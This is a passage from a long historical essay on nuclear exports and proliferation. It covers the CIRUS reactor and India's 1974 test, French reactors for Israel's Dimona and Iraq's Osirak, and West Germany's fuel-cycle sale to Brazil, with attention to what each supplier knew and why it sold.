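The American government was mostly concerned that India could call a nuclear explosion peaceful. The United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with "peaceful nuclear explosions", underground blasts meant to dig canals or release gas. In 1967 the Americans set off a 29-kiloton device under New Mexico to stimulate a gas field. If India said it wanted to do the same, it could argue that the plutonium from CIRUS was still serving peaceful purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty treats any nuclear explosive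 made by a non-nuclear state as equivalent to a weapon, but India had refused to sign it.

American officials put their own interpretation on record. In October 1970 the State Department warned the embassy in Delhi, in *GOI's PNE's Intentions* (1970), that India might otherwise make an explosive and then blame Washington for keeping silent. On 16 November the Americans gave the Indian atomic energy commission a formal note, which Sisco (1972) included in the papers he sent to the deputy secretary of state in *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments*. In the note, they argued that no one could distinguish the technology of peaceful explosives from that of nuclear weapons, and said the United States would regard the use of CIRUS plutonium in any nuclear explosive as a breach of the heavy-water contract. They threatened no penalty. Indian officials replied that they did not intend to develop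 weapons, but they claimed wide freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

Canada also warned India. In October 1971 Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau wrote to Indira Gandhi, by then India's prime minister, that Canada would have to reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian material in an explosive. Gandhi replied that the case was hypothetical.

Canadians disagreed about how seriously to take the danger. Gray, who had made the deal, visited India and told American diplomats in March 1972 that there was "no chance" of a test while Gandhi and her atomic energy chief, Homi Sethna, were in office. He thought India would need three or four years to prepare one. Officials at Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, told the Americans it would take a year at most, according to a State Department (1972) cable. The regulator's technical staff had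 better information about India's plutonium than Gray did, and had noticed that India had stopped publishing figures on it about 18 months earlier.

A seller's influence over a buyer that depends on it for fuel has limits, as Sisco's 1972 legal paper shows. The United States had also built two power reactors for India at Tarapur, which needed American enriched uranium, and it could threaten to cut off the supply. But India still owed about $15 million for the first load of fuel and $73 million on the loan that had financed the reactors, and it might stop paying if Washington stopped deliveries.

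Sisco's department preferred a fairly mild response if India went ahead, with a public statement of displeasure and an end to cooperation that might help India deliver a bomb. It thought a harsher response would lose Washington its remaining influence and a weaker one would encourage other countries to follow India.

### The explosion and the meaning of "peaceful"

At 8:05 a.m. on 18 May 1974, Indian scientists exploded a plutonium device about 100 metres under the Rajasthan desert at Pokhran. They announced a yield of 12 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, though outside estimates went as low as 8. Two hours later the Indian foreign secretary telephoned the American embassy to report a "peaceful nuclear explosion", which he said would keep India abreast of technology for mining and moving earth. Indian engineers later presented their data to an IAEA meeting on peaceful explosions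 and suggested using such explosions to stimulate oil reservoirs.

The plutonium almost certainly came from CIRUS. The other foreign-built reactors in India, at Tarapur and in Rajasthan, were open to inspectors. Sisco's legal paper had predicted in 1972 that India would use CIRUS because it was not inspected. This supports the case for safeguards, although Canadian inspectors told the Americans after the test that some fuel had also come out of the Rajasthan reactor suspiciously early. The same State Department (1974) cable from Ottawa put India's stock of weapons-grade plutonium at 50 to 100 kilograms, enough for 6 to 12 bombs, and the official who made the estimate thought the higher figure more likely.

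India insisted that it had broken no agreement, and its case was better than it sounds today. The contracts did not define "peaceful", the Americans had themselves exploded devices for civilian purposes, and India had not signed the treaty that barred states without nuclear weapons from carrying out such explosions. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, told Indian diplomats that an advanced country could control a peaceful explosion precisely but a beginner could not. Sarkar observes that this contradicted the earlier American position that the technology for peaceful explosions was indistinguishable from that for weapons.

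The weakness in India's case is that it had known for more than three years how its suppliers understood the promise. Bhabha's successors had no plutonium that was free of such a promise. According to the Carnegie Endowment, India now acknowledges that it tested a weapon design. But the Americans could not easily say that India had deceived them about its interest in explosives. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), an embassy cable written on the day of the test, reviewed India's public statements and found "no dissimulation". Indian officials had admitted to studying peaceful explosions and had never said what they would do next.

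### New rules for sellers

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the test and ended it formally in 1976. Its engineers feared that their power reactors would become known as a "do-it-yourself bomb kit". They left behind a second power reactor in Rajasthan that India had to finish on its own. The Globe and Mail (1998) reported that a ban on most nuclear trade and research between the two countries was still in force that year.

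Washington reacted more quietly. Kissinger told American diplomats to keep their comments low-key, and in June 1974 the group of countries that gave India economic aid increased it by $200 million, to $1.4 billion, because high oil prices had hurt the Indian economy. Kissinger publicly blamed a Canadian reactor without adequate safeguards, though American officials knew this was only part of the explanation. In August the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) acknowledged that India had apparently used American heavy water in exactly the way the United States had warned it against. The paper urged officials to raise the matter so that other governments would not think American terms meaningless, but advised waiting until India had given assurances about Tarapur.

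The bigger changes concerned future sales. In 1975 the main nuclear exporters, later known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began meeting privately in London. The group included France, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so was not bound by its export rules. Members wanted to prevent competition from weakening their conditions of sale, while some of them were selling fuel-cycle plants to Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan. The guidelines they published through the IAEA in 1978 required buyers to promise not to make any kind of nuclear explosive, which closed the gap India had used. They also required safeguards on the exported items and asked suppliers to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

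The US Congress went further with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Paul Leventhal, a campaigner against proliferation who had worked on the legislation as a Senate aide, wrote in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* (2005) that the discovery of America's secret part in supplying the reactor's heavy water had led Congress to pass the act. The commission's staff had described that part as widely known by August 1974, but few in Congress had paid attention to it before.

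The act was a response to India, and India was also its first serious test. Washington had promised to fuel Tarapur for 25 years, but India would not open its other plants to inspection. In 1980 American regulators refused to license the next shipments. President Carter made an exception and overruled them, partly because he wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Senate held hearings and then allowed the exports by two votes. Two years later France took over the supply.

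Neither the new rules nor the loss of foreign help stopped India's programme. CIRUS kept running and supplied most of the plutonium for Indian weapons until a larger Indian-built reactor, Dhruva, started up in the mid-1980s. Pakistan responded to the 1974 test with a programme of its own. India exploded five more devices in May 1998 and this time called them weapons. Pakistan held its own tests within weeks.

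### The deal of 2005 to 2008

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Manmohan Singh, India's prime minister, announced that the United States would seek full civilian nuclear trade with India. Reversing US policy took three years. India divided its reactors into civilian and military groups and agreed to place 14 of 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards. Congress exempted India from the 1978 requirement that safeguards cover all of a buyer's nuclear activities. The suppliers' group had adopted the same requirement in 1992, so it also had to make an exception. It granted one in Vienna on 6 September 2008, after objections from several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. Singh's government had helped by repeating its pledge not to test again. The United States and India signed their 123 agreement that October.

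The Bush administration's main reason for the deal was strategic. It saw a democratic India as a friend in Asia and a counterweight to China, much as Eisenhower had when he visited Delhi in 1959. It also argued that India would never give up its weapons, had not sold nuclear technology to others, and would accept more inspections with the deal than without it. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, also told Congress that even two reactor contracts would create thousands of American jobs, and in September 2008 India wrote that it intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of American reactor capacity.

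Critics answered that the deal would help India make bombs even if every imported item stayed in civilian use. India had little uranium of its own and was short of it in 2008. By importing fuel for its civilian power stations, it could save domestic uranium for the eight power reactors and the plutonium plants that inspectors would not see. K. Subrahmanyam, an influential Indian strategist, had recommended this in 2005. Critics also thought the exception was unfair to countries that had given up the bomb in return for nuclear trade, and expected others to demand the same treatment. China soon agreed to sell Pakistan two more power reactors, although Pakistan had no waiver.

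CIRUS embarrassed both sides, and Arms Control Wonk (2005), a nuclear policy blog, predicted that no plant would cause more trouble in the talks. Listing it as civilian would have meant admitting that it had always belonged on that list, while listing it as military would have meant that Washington openly accepted a breach of contract. India avoided the choice by promising to close the reactor, which it did in 2010. The plutonium that the reactor had already made stayed outside inspection.

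The critics' argument about fuel is sound, but the deal's effect on the Indian arsenal is difficult to measure. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in 2025. Its estimate for Pakistan, which had no such deal, rose from about 60 to 170 over the same period, so India might have expanded at the same rate without imported uranium.

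The commercial benefits went mostly to others. In 2010 the Indian parliament passed a law that let nuclear plant operators claim damages from their suppliers after an accident. American companies would not build on those terms, and Westinghouse, which hoped to supply six reactors at Kovvada on the east coast, went bankrupt in 2017. A French plan for six reactors at Jaitapur also stalled. Russia, whose state company could accept more risk, won the only new foreign orders, for four large reactors at Kudankulam in the south. In December 2025 India replaced the law with one that narrowed suppliers' liability and opened nuclear power to private companies. In 2026 the only American power reactors in India were still the two at Tarapur, which started up in 1969.

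Money may still have mattered in 2008 despite these poor sales, since American officials expected orders. But the strategic motive is easier to see because Washington kept the agreement and went on building its partnership with India long after the orders had failed to arrive. Washington could also grant the waiver and still fear proliferation. India already had the bomb, so American officials could believe that trade would add little to the danger there, while they continued to oppose enrichment in Iran.

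Canada also returned to the market. It signed a new nuclear agreement with India in 2010, and in 2015 a Canadian company began shipping uranium there, this time only for reactors under IAEA safeguards.

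## French reactors for Israel and Iraq

Canada's diplomats learned of the reactor for India only after Canada's atomic energy company had agreed to build it. Two French prime ministers, by contrast, approved a reactor for Israel at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and the officials who arranged the sale knew that Israel wanted plutonium for weapons. In the 1970s France also sold a reactor to Iraq, and this time it tried to limit what the buyer could do with it. Because France made both sales, comparing them helps distinguish a government that overlooks a danger from one that accepts it.

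### The agreement on Dimona

In 1955 David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, ordered a secret study of how Israel could make nuclear explosives. He gave the job to Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defence ministry, who wanted to buy as complete a package as possible from abroad. Israel first asked the United States, requesting help with a 10-megawatt heavy-water reactor in 1956, according to Cohen and Burr's *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (2015). American officials replied that a reactor able to produce plutonium would need stricter safeguards than the two countries had agreed, and Israel dropped the request. It later accepted a much smaller American research reactor, which also served as cover for the larger project.

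France was more willing to help Israel because Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956 and already supported the rebels fighting French rule in Algeria. In September the French and Israeli atomic energy commissions agreed in principle on a small research reactor. French leaders approved it in October at Sèvres, near Paris, where Britain, France and Israel were secretly planning to attack Egypt. This first agreement did not include a reprocessing plant.

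Britain, France and Israel made a humiliating withdrawal from Egypt under American and Soviet pressure, including a Soviet threat to attack all three with rockets. France then sped up its bomb programme and offered Israel more nuclear help. Over the next year, the plan for a small reactor became a plan for one comparable to the G-1 at Marcoule, which made plutonium for French weapons. France also agreed to help build a reprocessing plant, which Israel would hide underground.

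Peres still had to win over Christian Pineau, the French foreign minister. Pineau feared that the Americans would punish France by obstructing its own nuclear programme, and that the Soviet Union might give Egypt nuclear weapons in reply, according to *France's government was collapsing, but Peres would not take 'non'* in The Times of Israel. Peres told him that the reactor was peaceful, that Israel would consult France if that ever changed, and that Moscow might arm Egypt anyway. Pineau agreed. The prime minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, signed on 1 October 1957, as his government fell, and backdated his letter by a day so that it would be valid, according to the Center for Israel Education's *September 30, 1957*.

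### What French officials knew and wanted

The most direct testimony comes from Francis Perrin, a physicist and high commissioner of France's atomic energy agency from 1951 to 1970. In 1986 he told the Sunday Times that France had built the reprocessing plant and worked with Israel on weapon design. French scientists had learned some of the secrets in the wartime American bomb project, and Perrin said they felt they "could give the secrets to Israel provided they kept it to themselves". Foreign Policy's *Heavy Water Cheaters* (1987), which quotes him, concludes that France certainly meant to let Israel make nuclear weapons. The Jerusalem Post, reporting on a biography of Peres, describes an earlier secret pledge to cooperate on weapons research.

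Perrin was speaking almost thirty years later, but the plant supports his account, because Israel had no nuclear power stations and therefore no civilian need to recycle fuel. The reactor's design also points to weapons. In *Interview with André Finkelstein by Avner Cohen* (Cohen, 1993), Finkelstein, a former official of the French commission, confirmed that the Israelis had asked for a reactor whose power they could raise later, and that the French understood why. He admitted that he was only partly informed and had never seen the contract.

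Finkelstein thought that many French politicians sincerely wanted to help Israel survive. The war in Algeria had also produced strong feeling against the Arab world, and Israel was a friendly state in the region. Money was another motive. Guy Mollet, prime minister until mid-1957, said he would sell the reactor at a very high price, and Israel had to buy two dilapidated ships as part of the payment. A general on the commission's governing committee supported the deal with an argument that Finkelstein called stupid. He claimed that half of America's physicists were Jewish and must be passing secrets to Israel, and that France could then share in them.

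These officials also did not think other countries should be kept from having the bomb. Pierre Mendès France, prime minister in 1954, came home from Washington that year comparing diplomacy to a meeting of gangsters in which a man without a gun was nobody. His successors even discussed building a plant with West Germany and Italy to enrich uranium for weapons. Pineau objected to the Israeli sale because of what Washington and Moscow might do to France or the Middle East if they found out. In the earlier inequality, the French put *d*, the chance that the sale would help to produce a bomb, very high. But they thought an Israeli bomb would do France little harm as long as the sale stayed secret.

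### Norwegian water and a textile factory

Dimona also needed heavy water. In February 1959 Norway agreed to sell Israel 20 tons that it had earlier sold to Britain. Norway bought the water back, and it went directly from Britain to Israel. The Norwegian foreign ministry insisted that Israel promise to use it peacefully and grant a right of inspection. But as in Canada, the people who knew most about the reactor were the keenest to sell. Gunnar Randers, the head of Norway's atomic energy institute, had written in August 1957 that Israel wanted the water for a 40-megawatt "production reactor", a type built to make plutonium. According to Cohen and Burr, Randers was willing to be "creative" about controls and did not keep senior diplomats fully informed.

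Foreign Policy concluded that Israel had broken its promise to Norway. No other supplier could legally have provided enough heavy water to start the reactor, and a reactor of this type loses only about half a percent of its water a year, so most of the Norwegian water must still have been there in the 1980s. At its declared power of 24 megawatts, the reactor could make about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for one bomb by the IAEA's measure. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who had worked at Dimona, said it made 40 kilograms a year, which would have required more than 100 megawatts.

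American officials found out about the project late. In September 1960 the American ambassador's party saw the construction site from a helicopter and asked what it was. Their Israeli host improvised, saying it was a textile plant. That November a French atomic energy official told the Americans that his commission was not helping Israel to build a power reactor. This was literally true, because Dimona was not meant to produce electricity.

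On 8 December American intelligence agencies judged that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the site. Eight days later the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told the American secretary of state, Christian Herter, that France had helped to build a "replica" of the Marcoule plant and would get back any plutonium it produced. He seems not to have mentioned the underground plant for extracting plutonium, which Israel would not have needed under that arrangement. By January France was assuring Washington that the reactor was for "exclusively peaceful use".

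Canada had at least wanted India to keep its promise of peaceful use, but France and Israel both knew that Israel's promise was false, and they needed it to deceive the Americans and the Arab governments.

Eisenhower wanted IAEA inspectors at Dimona, but he had only weeks left in office and did not want a public quarrel. Ben-Gurion refused international inspection "until all reactors are treated as equals". In 1963 the United States sent Israel 3.9 tons of heavy water, which Israel pledged to use peacefully. By 1968 the CIA had told President Lyndon Johnson that Israel had made bombs, and President Nixon later accepted them as long as Israel kept them secret.

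### De Gaulle's order

Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958 and wanted to end the war in Algeria, which required better relations with Arab governments. In 1960 his government told Israel that France would stop helping with the reprocessing plant. De Gaulle wrote in his memoirs that atomic bombs might one day have come out of it, so he, at least, understood the plant's military potential.

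The order had little effect. Ertaud, who ran the French company set up for the project, told Finkelstein that Paris had told him to dismiss all his staff. The same day, the Israelis started another company and hired the same people. The two governments formally ended their cooperation in 1961, but French firms helped finish the site. Finkelstein suspected that de Gaulle knew this and mainly needed an official position to show the Arabs.

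De Gaulle changed policy because France had less to gain from helping Israel, not because he had new information about Israel's plans. France now wanted peace with the people Israel had been a useful ally against. De Gaulle may also have disliked sharing weapons technology on principle, since he cancelled the enrichment plan with West Germany and Italy too. But if he had thought an Israeli bomb a serious danger to France, he could have checked whether French companies were obeying him.

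### The sale to Iraq

After the price of oil rose steeply in 1973, France needed money to pay for it. Prime Minister Jacques Chirac went to Iraq to sign an oil contract and sell as many French goods as he could. Finkelstein said that the Iraqis asked for a gas-cooled graphite reactor like those at Marcoule, and that Chirac agreed without consulting anybody. Reiter wrote in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005) that such a reactor could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year.

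In Finkelstein's account, a commercial rivalry stopped the sale. The state electricity company had switched to another type of reactor, and its head, Marcel Boiteux, feared that the atomic energy commission would use the Iraqi order to bring graphite reactors back. He pointed out to President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing that France made its own military plutonium in these reactors. Giscard cancelled the offer and told officials to find something else to sell Iraq, "as expensive as possible". The commission chose a copy of Osiris, its latest research reactor, and had to push the Iraqis to accept it.

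Finkelstein was recalling events from almost twenty years earlier, partly at second hand, and he dated Chirac's visit about a year earlier than Reiter dates the negotiations. But Reiter confirms the main point, that Iraq wanted the graphite reactor and got Osiris. Giscard acted as soon as somebody told him about the danger. Before that, by Finkelstein's account, nobody had considered the politics. He called France "the most irresponsible country on nonproliferation", apart from Canada, which had sold India its reactor.

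The 1975 agreement gave Iraq a 70-megawatt reactor and a small companion reactor, together known as Osirak, with fuel enriched to 93 percent. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, so IAEA inspectors would have access, which they did not have at Dimona. But on 8 September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, said publicly that the purchase was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". After that, French leaders could no longer plausibly claim not to know what Iraq might want.

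### Fuel, laboratories and inspectors

Iraq could have used Osirak to get material for a bomb either by taking the highly enriched uranium out of fresh fuel or by putting natural uranium around the reactor's core and extracting the plutonium that formed. Osirak used ordinary water rather than heavy water, so it was a poor source of plutonium compared with Dimona. The CIA estimated that it could produce about 1 kilogram a year, Iraq's own scientists 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. By the IAEA's measure of 8 kilograms per bomb, Iraq would have needed between one and eight years to produce enough plutonium for each bomb.

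In the late 1970s French engineers developed a fuel called Caramel, enriched to only about 7 percent, which could run the reactor but could not serve directly as the core of a bomb. France asked Iraq to take it instead of the 93 percent fuel. Iraq refused, and France kept to the original contract, largely because Caramel was not yet ready for commercial sale. In 1980 France delivered about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. It contained about 11 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half of what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

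France took other precautions without telling Iraq. On 25 July 1980 a French official described them to American diplomats and asked for absolute secrecy. France was irradiating the fuel before shipping it, which he said made it unusable in a weapon. The radiation would have made the uranium harder, though not impossible, to recover. France would also allow only one load at a time and keep French staff at the site. *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam’s nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021) reports the conversation from declassified cables.

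The French hid the irradiation of the fuel from the buyer, so they cannot have meant it to reassure the buyer. They may have been trying to reassure Washington, which had been pressing them. But irradiating the fuel took effort and risked a dispute with an important customer, so the French probably did take the danger seriously.

Italy was selling Iraq "hot cells", shielded laboratories where technicians can handle radioactive material by remote control and can also separate plutonium. In July 1979, American diplomats told Italy of their strong belief that Iraq was seeking a nuclear capability, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*. A State Department assessment listed diversion of the French fuel as one way for Iraq to get material for a bomb, but said Iraq might not yet have a fixed plan.

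Reiter thinks inspections could have stopped Iraq from making a bomb. Making enough plutonium for one would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool, with French technicians present every day and cameras probably watching. It would also have used so much fuel that France would have noticed and could have cut off the supply. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was less confident because inspectors would come every two weeks at most, and Iraq could blind the cameras by switching off the lights and claiming a wartime blackout. After Iran bombed the site in 1980, during the Iran-Iraq war, Iraq kept inspectors out for some months. Some French staff stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

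French technicians were therefore the most important safeguard, but they would not have stayed permanently. Finkelstein thought it would not be difficult to place natural uranium in the pool. He said the French on the spot would know what was going on, but he was referring to the period of construction and early operation.

### The bombing of Osirak

Israel did not trust these safeguards. Its agents blew up reactor parts in a French factory in April 1979, and they may have murdered scientists working for Iraq. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started up. The raid killed at least ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

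Many politicians have credited the raid with keeping the bomb from Saddam Hussein, arguing that Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, still holds that the attack delayed Iraq longer than technical problems would have.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and concluded instead that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Having lost its reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which was slower and more difficult. The programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the verge of being able to make a bomb. Soon after the raid, in an intelligence assessment of August 1981 quoted by Daragahi, the State Department had judged that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest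 in nuclear weapons.

Reiter agrees that the raid probably increased Saddam's commitment, but he writes that in December 1979 Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a weapon. This is hard to reconcile with Braut-Hegghammer's finding that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the raid, unless the order had led to little organised work by 1981. If she is right, the raid destroyed a reactor that inspectors could watch and encouraged a larger effort hidden from them. Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its programme. But Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait and bring about that war. *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (Messmer, 2024) treats Osirak as a warning about miscalculation.

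The episode adds another risk for sellers. Even if France was right that Iraq would never get a bomb's worth of plutonium from Osirak, the sale could still have made an Iraqi bomb more likely by frightening Israel into an attack that made Iraq try harder to build one. The French precautions did not reduce this danger, and because they were secret, they could not reassure Israel.

François Mitterrand, who became president of France two weeks before the raid, was friendlier to Israel and stricter about nuclear exports than his predecessors. His government insisted that any rebuilt reactor run on Caramel fuel. It did not rebuild Osirak, although Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay.

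### Kroenig's explanation

*Exporting the Bomb*, by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2010), begins with France's help to Israel and rejects the common view that governments sell such help for money. Kroenig argues that when a country gets the bomb, it hurts states strong enough to invade that country more than it hurts weaker ones. The stronger states can no longer invade or credibly threaten to, and their allies may need their protection less. A state that could never have invaded loses none of this, and it may gain if the new bomb restrains a stronger rival. Kroenig's argument implies that *C* in the earlier inequality is small for such a supplier and may be negative.

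He predicts from this that a state is more likely to give sensitive nuclear help when it is weak relative to the buyer, when the two share an enemy, and when it does not depend on a superpower for its security. Superpowers feel threatened by new nuclear states anywhere, so they press the states that depend on them not to help.

Dimona fits the first two predictions well. France could not have invaded Israel, and both countries saw Nasser's Egypt as an enemy. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), who is otherwise sceptical of Kroenig's model, finds it convincing here. De Gaulle's change of policy fits too, because an Israeli bomb was less useful to France once he wanted peace in Algeria. The prediction about superpowers fits less well. Pineau feared American sanctions, but France hid the sale from Washington and went ahead, which suggests that a state that depends on a superpower can still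 help if it expects to keep the secret. Mollet's high price shows that he wanted the money as well, even if he would not have sold the same plant to Egypt.

Osirak is harder to explain this way. France and Iraq had no common enemy that an Iraqi bomb would have restrained, and France was also selling reactors to Iran, Iraq's main rival. If French leaders had wanted Iraq to have a bomb, they would have kept to Chirac's offer of a graphite reactor. Their behaviour makes more sense if they wanted Iraqi oil and orders, thought an Iraqi bomb undesirable, and believed they could keep the risk low enough. Kroenig could answer that his theory concerns more sensitive help, such as reprocessing plants and bomb designs, rather than research reactors. In that case, money could still explain the many less sensitive sales.

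The Italian laboratories are harder for Kroenig to explain, since Wellerstein lists Italy's help to Iraq among the cases of sensitive assistance. Italy relied on the United States for its defence through NATO, and American diplomats had told it what they thought Iraq was doing, so by Kroenig's reasoning it should have held back. According to Daragahi, American officials feared that Italy would offer Iraq advanced nuclear technology to improve its own chances of winning weapons contracts.

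## Fuel-cycle plants for Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan

American allies besides Italy sold nuclear technology against American advice. In the mid-1970s West Germany agreed to supply fuel-cycle plants to Brazil, and a French company contracted to build reprocessing plants in South Korea and Pakistan. The United States objected to all three projects before the sellers had delivered much, so the West German and French governments were warned of the danger early. West Germany went ahead anyway, but France gave up both contracts.

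### Why West Germany sold to Brazil

Brazil ordered its first power reactor from the American company Westinghouse in 1971 and expected to run it on American enriched uranium. Brazil imported almost all of its oil, and after oil prices began to rise steeply in 1973, its military government planned eight nuclear power stations. Then, in the summer of 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission ran out of enrichment capacity. Gall (1976), in *Atoms for Brazil, dangers for all*, reported that the commission stopped signing new fuel contracts and made 45 existing foreign ones conditional, including two of Brazil's. The Brazilian government wanted its own enrichment and reprocessing plants, but the US government would not let American companies sell them.

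West Germany and Brazil signed an agreement on 27 June 1975 covering up to eight reactors, a fuel factory, a pilot reprocessing plant and cooperation in enrichment. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) puts its value at about 12 billion marks, which made it the largest export deal in German history.

The German builder, Kraftwerk Union (KWU), belonged to Siemens and AEG and badly needed the work. Patti and Spektor (2020), in *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency*, describe a severe cash crisis and pressure from unions to find customers abroad. The CIA's *The FRG-Brazil Nuclear Sale* (1977) estimated that KWU had to sell six or seven reactors a year to be profitable. Eight reactors for Brazil would cover little more than one year at that rate, but they made up half of all the foreign orders the German industry had won since 1968. The report also estimated that losing them could eliminate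 20,000 jobs. In March 1977, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt gave the American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, his own figures on jobs and said that this aspect was extraordinarily important to him personally.

The fuel-cycle plants, however, were worth little in themselves. The CIA analysts judged that if Brazil gave them up and still bought the reactors, West Germany's loss would be marginal. Gall called such plants "sweeteners", which German and French companies offered because their American competitors could not. West Germany included the plants, the most dangerous part of the deal, to sell the profitable reactors.

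West Germany did refuse to sell Brazil the centrifuges it wanted. West German officials had decided against exporting them by May 1974, but Patti and Spektor found that the officials did not tell the Brazilians at once, probably for fear of losing the contract. Bandarra gives more credit for the refusal to Britain and the Netherlands, which shared the enrichment company Urenco with West Germany and vetoed the export of its technology. West Germany instead offered the jet nozzle, an experimental German process that used so much electricity that officials thought Brazil could hardly make bomb material with it. They were too confident, since South Africa later adapted the process to make weapons-grade uranium.

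### American protests and German answers

In March 1975 Fred Iklé, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked Bonn to wait until the main suppliers had agreed on common rules. *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State* records the reply that the West German ambassador, Berndt von Staden, brought on 21 March. Bonn thought it had obtained the best terms it could and that, given the "legitimate interests of our nuclear industry", it should not delay further. Iklé answered that there were too few inspectors and that reprocessing plants were hard to inspect. He added that the United States had more than fifty reactors but no reprocessing plant in operation, so it was fair to ask why Brazil wanted one.

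Bonn had a good legal case for the sale under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful trade. Brazil, which had refused to sign the treaty, accepted IAEA inspection of the German plants and of anything it later built with German know-how. Schmidt told journalists in Washington that Brazil had taken on greater duties than a treaty member would have. He exaggerated, since Brazil, unlike a member without nuclear weapons, could still build plants with its own technology and keep them closed to inspectors. According to Gall, semi-official commentary in the Brazilian press welcomed this freedom, saying that German-trained technicians might later develop Brazilian technology and that Brazil had not permanently given up nuclear explosives.

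The German negotiators also accused the Americans of wanting the contract for themselves, and of discriminating against poorer countries. Peter Hermes, the foreign ministry official who led the talks, lost his temper in Washington in February 1977. When the Americans said again that Brazil could use civilian technology to make a bomb, he replied, "India was supplied by others." Hilfrich (2014) observes in *Roots of Animosity* that by saying this Hermes accepted the American argument that civilian programmes could lead to bombs, which he always denied in Brazil's case.

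Some of Hermes's colleagues had accepted it long before. Hellmuth Roth, the ministry's disarmament specialist, raised the American objections in a memorandum in February 1975. Before the signing he wrote a harsher one, calling the idea that the sale was compatible with non-proliferation a "self-delusion". He asked that it be shown to the foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, who wrote a note on it suggesting consultations. These never took place, and in November officials filed the memorandum as "no longer urgent". As in Canada twenty years earlier, the officials who promoted trade prevailed, but in Bonn those who were worried put their objections in writing before the government signed.

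Schmidt could ignore Washington more easily because Kissinger did not want to press him. Kissinger was cultivating Brazil's military government as an ally in South America. When newspapers attacked the deal in June 1975, he told his staff, "We are not a nonproliferation agency," and he later apologised to the Brazilians. In July he told the Soviet foreign minister that he did not think Brazil had decided to build a bomb, but that a complete fuel cycle created the possibility. Around the same time George Vest, who ran the State Department's politico-military bureau, asked him to correct Schmidt, who had been telling the press that Washington had not made "a single criticism". In *FRG Nuclear Sale to Brazil*, Vest wrote that the "fundamental objection" was to the sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Kissinger saw the danger but did not think it was worth a quarrel with two allies,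 and he rejected the request.

Jimmy Carter had campaigned against the sale, and after he became president in January 1977 he set out to stop it. His officials offered Brazil guaranteed supplies of American fuel in place of its own plants, but after the events of 1974 neither Brazil nor West Germany trusted that offer. Because the American campaign was public, the sale also became a test of national pride, and Schmidt complained to Vance that he would lose face at home if he gave way. He had the blueprints for the plants sent to Brazil before Carter could announce his new policy that April. The CIA analysts thought Schmidt was betting that Carter would not punish his strongest ally, and Carter did not.

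Hilfrich concludes that Bonn left the military side of the deal to the United States. In terms of the earlier inequality, Schmidt's government seems to have accepted that *d* was above zero but judged *C* to be very low, because a Brazilian bomb would trouble the United States and Argentina long before it troubled West Germany. American and French pressure did change what West Germany sold afterwards. In June 1977 it promised to export no more reprocessing plants, except to Brazil, and quietly dropped similar plans with Iran. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *German Nuclear Export Policy and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the government never again encouraged companies to sell such technology outside the West.

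### What Brazil built

Most of the deal was never completed. Only one of the eight reactors, Angra 2, ever produced electricity, and not until 2000. Engineers shut down the pilot jet-nozzle plant before it had enriched any uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil's Nuclear History*. The agreement was still in force fifty years after it was signed, and the German broadcaster DW noted that it had outlasted Germany's nuclear power stations.

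Brazil's armed forces disliked the inspections that came with the German plants and suspected that the jet nozzle would make money for Germany but enrich little uranium. In 1979 the government secretly started the "parallel programme", which inspectors did not cover. The navy developed centrifuges, the army planned a graphite reactor suited to making plutonium, and the air force studied laser enrichment. A shaft 300 metres deep was also dug for a nuclear test at Cachimbo, in the Amazon. Only the navy succeeded, enriching uranium in the laboratory by 1982 and reaching 20 percent by 1989.

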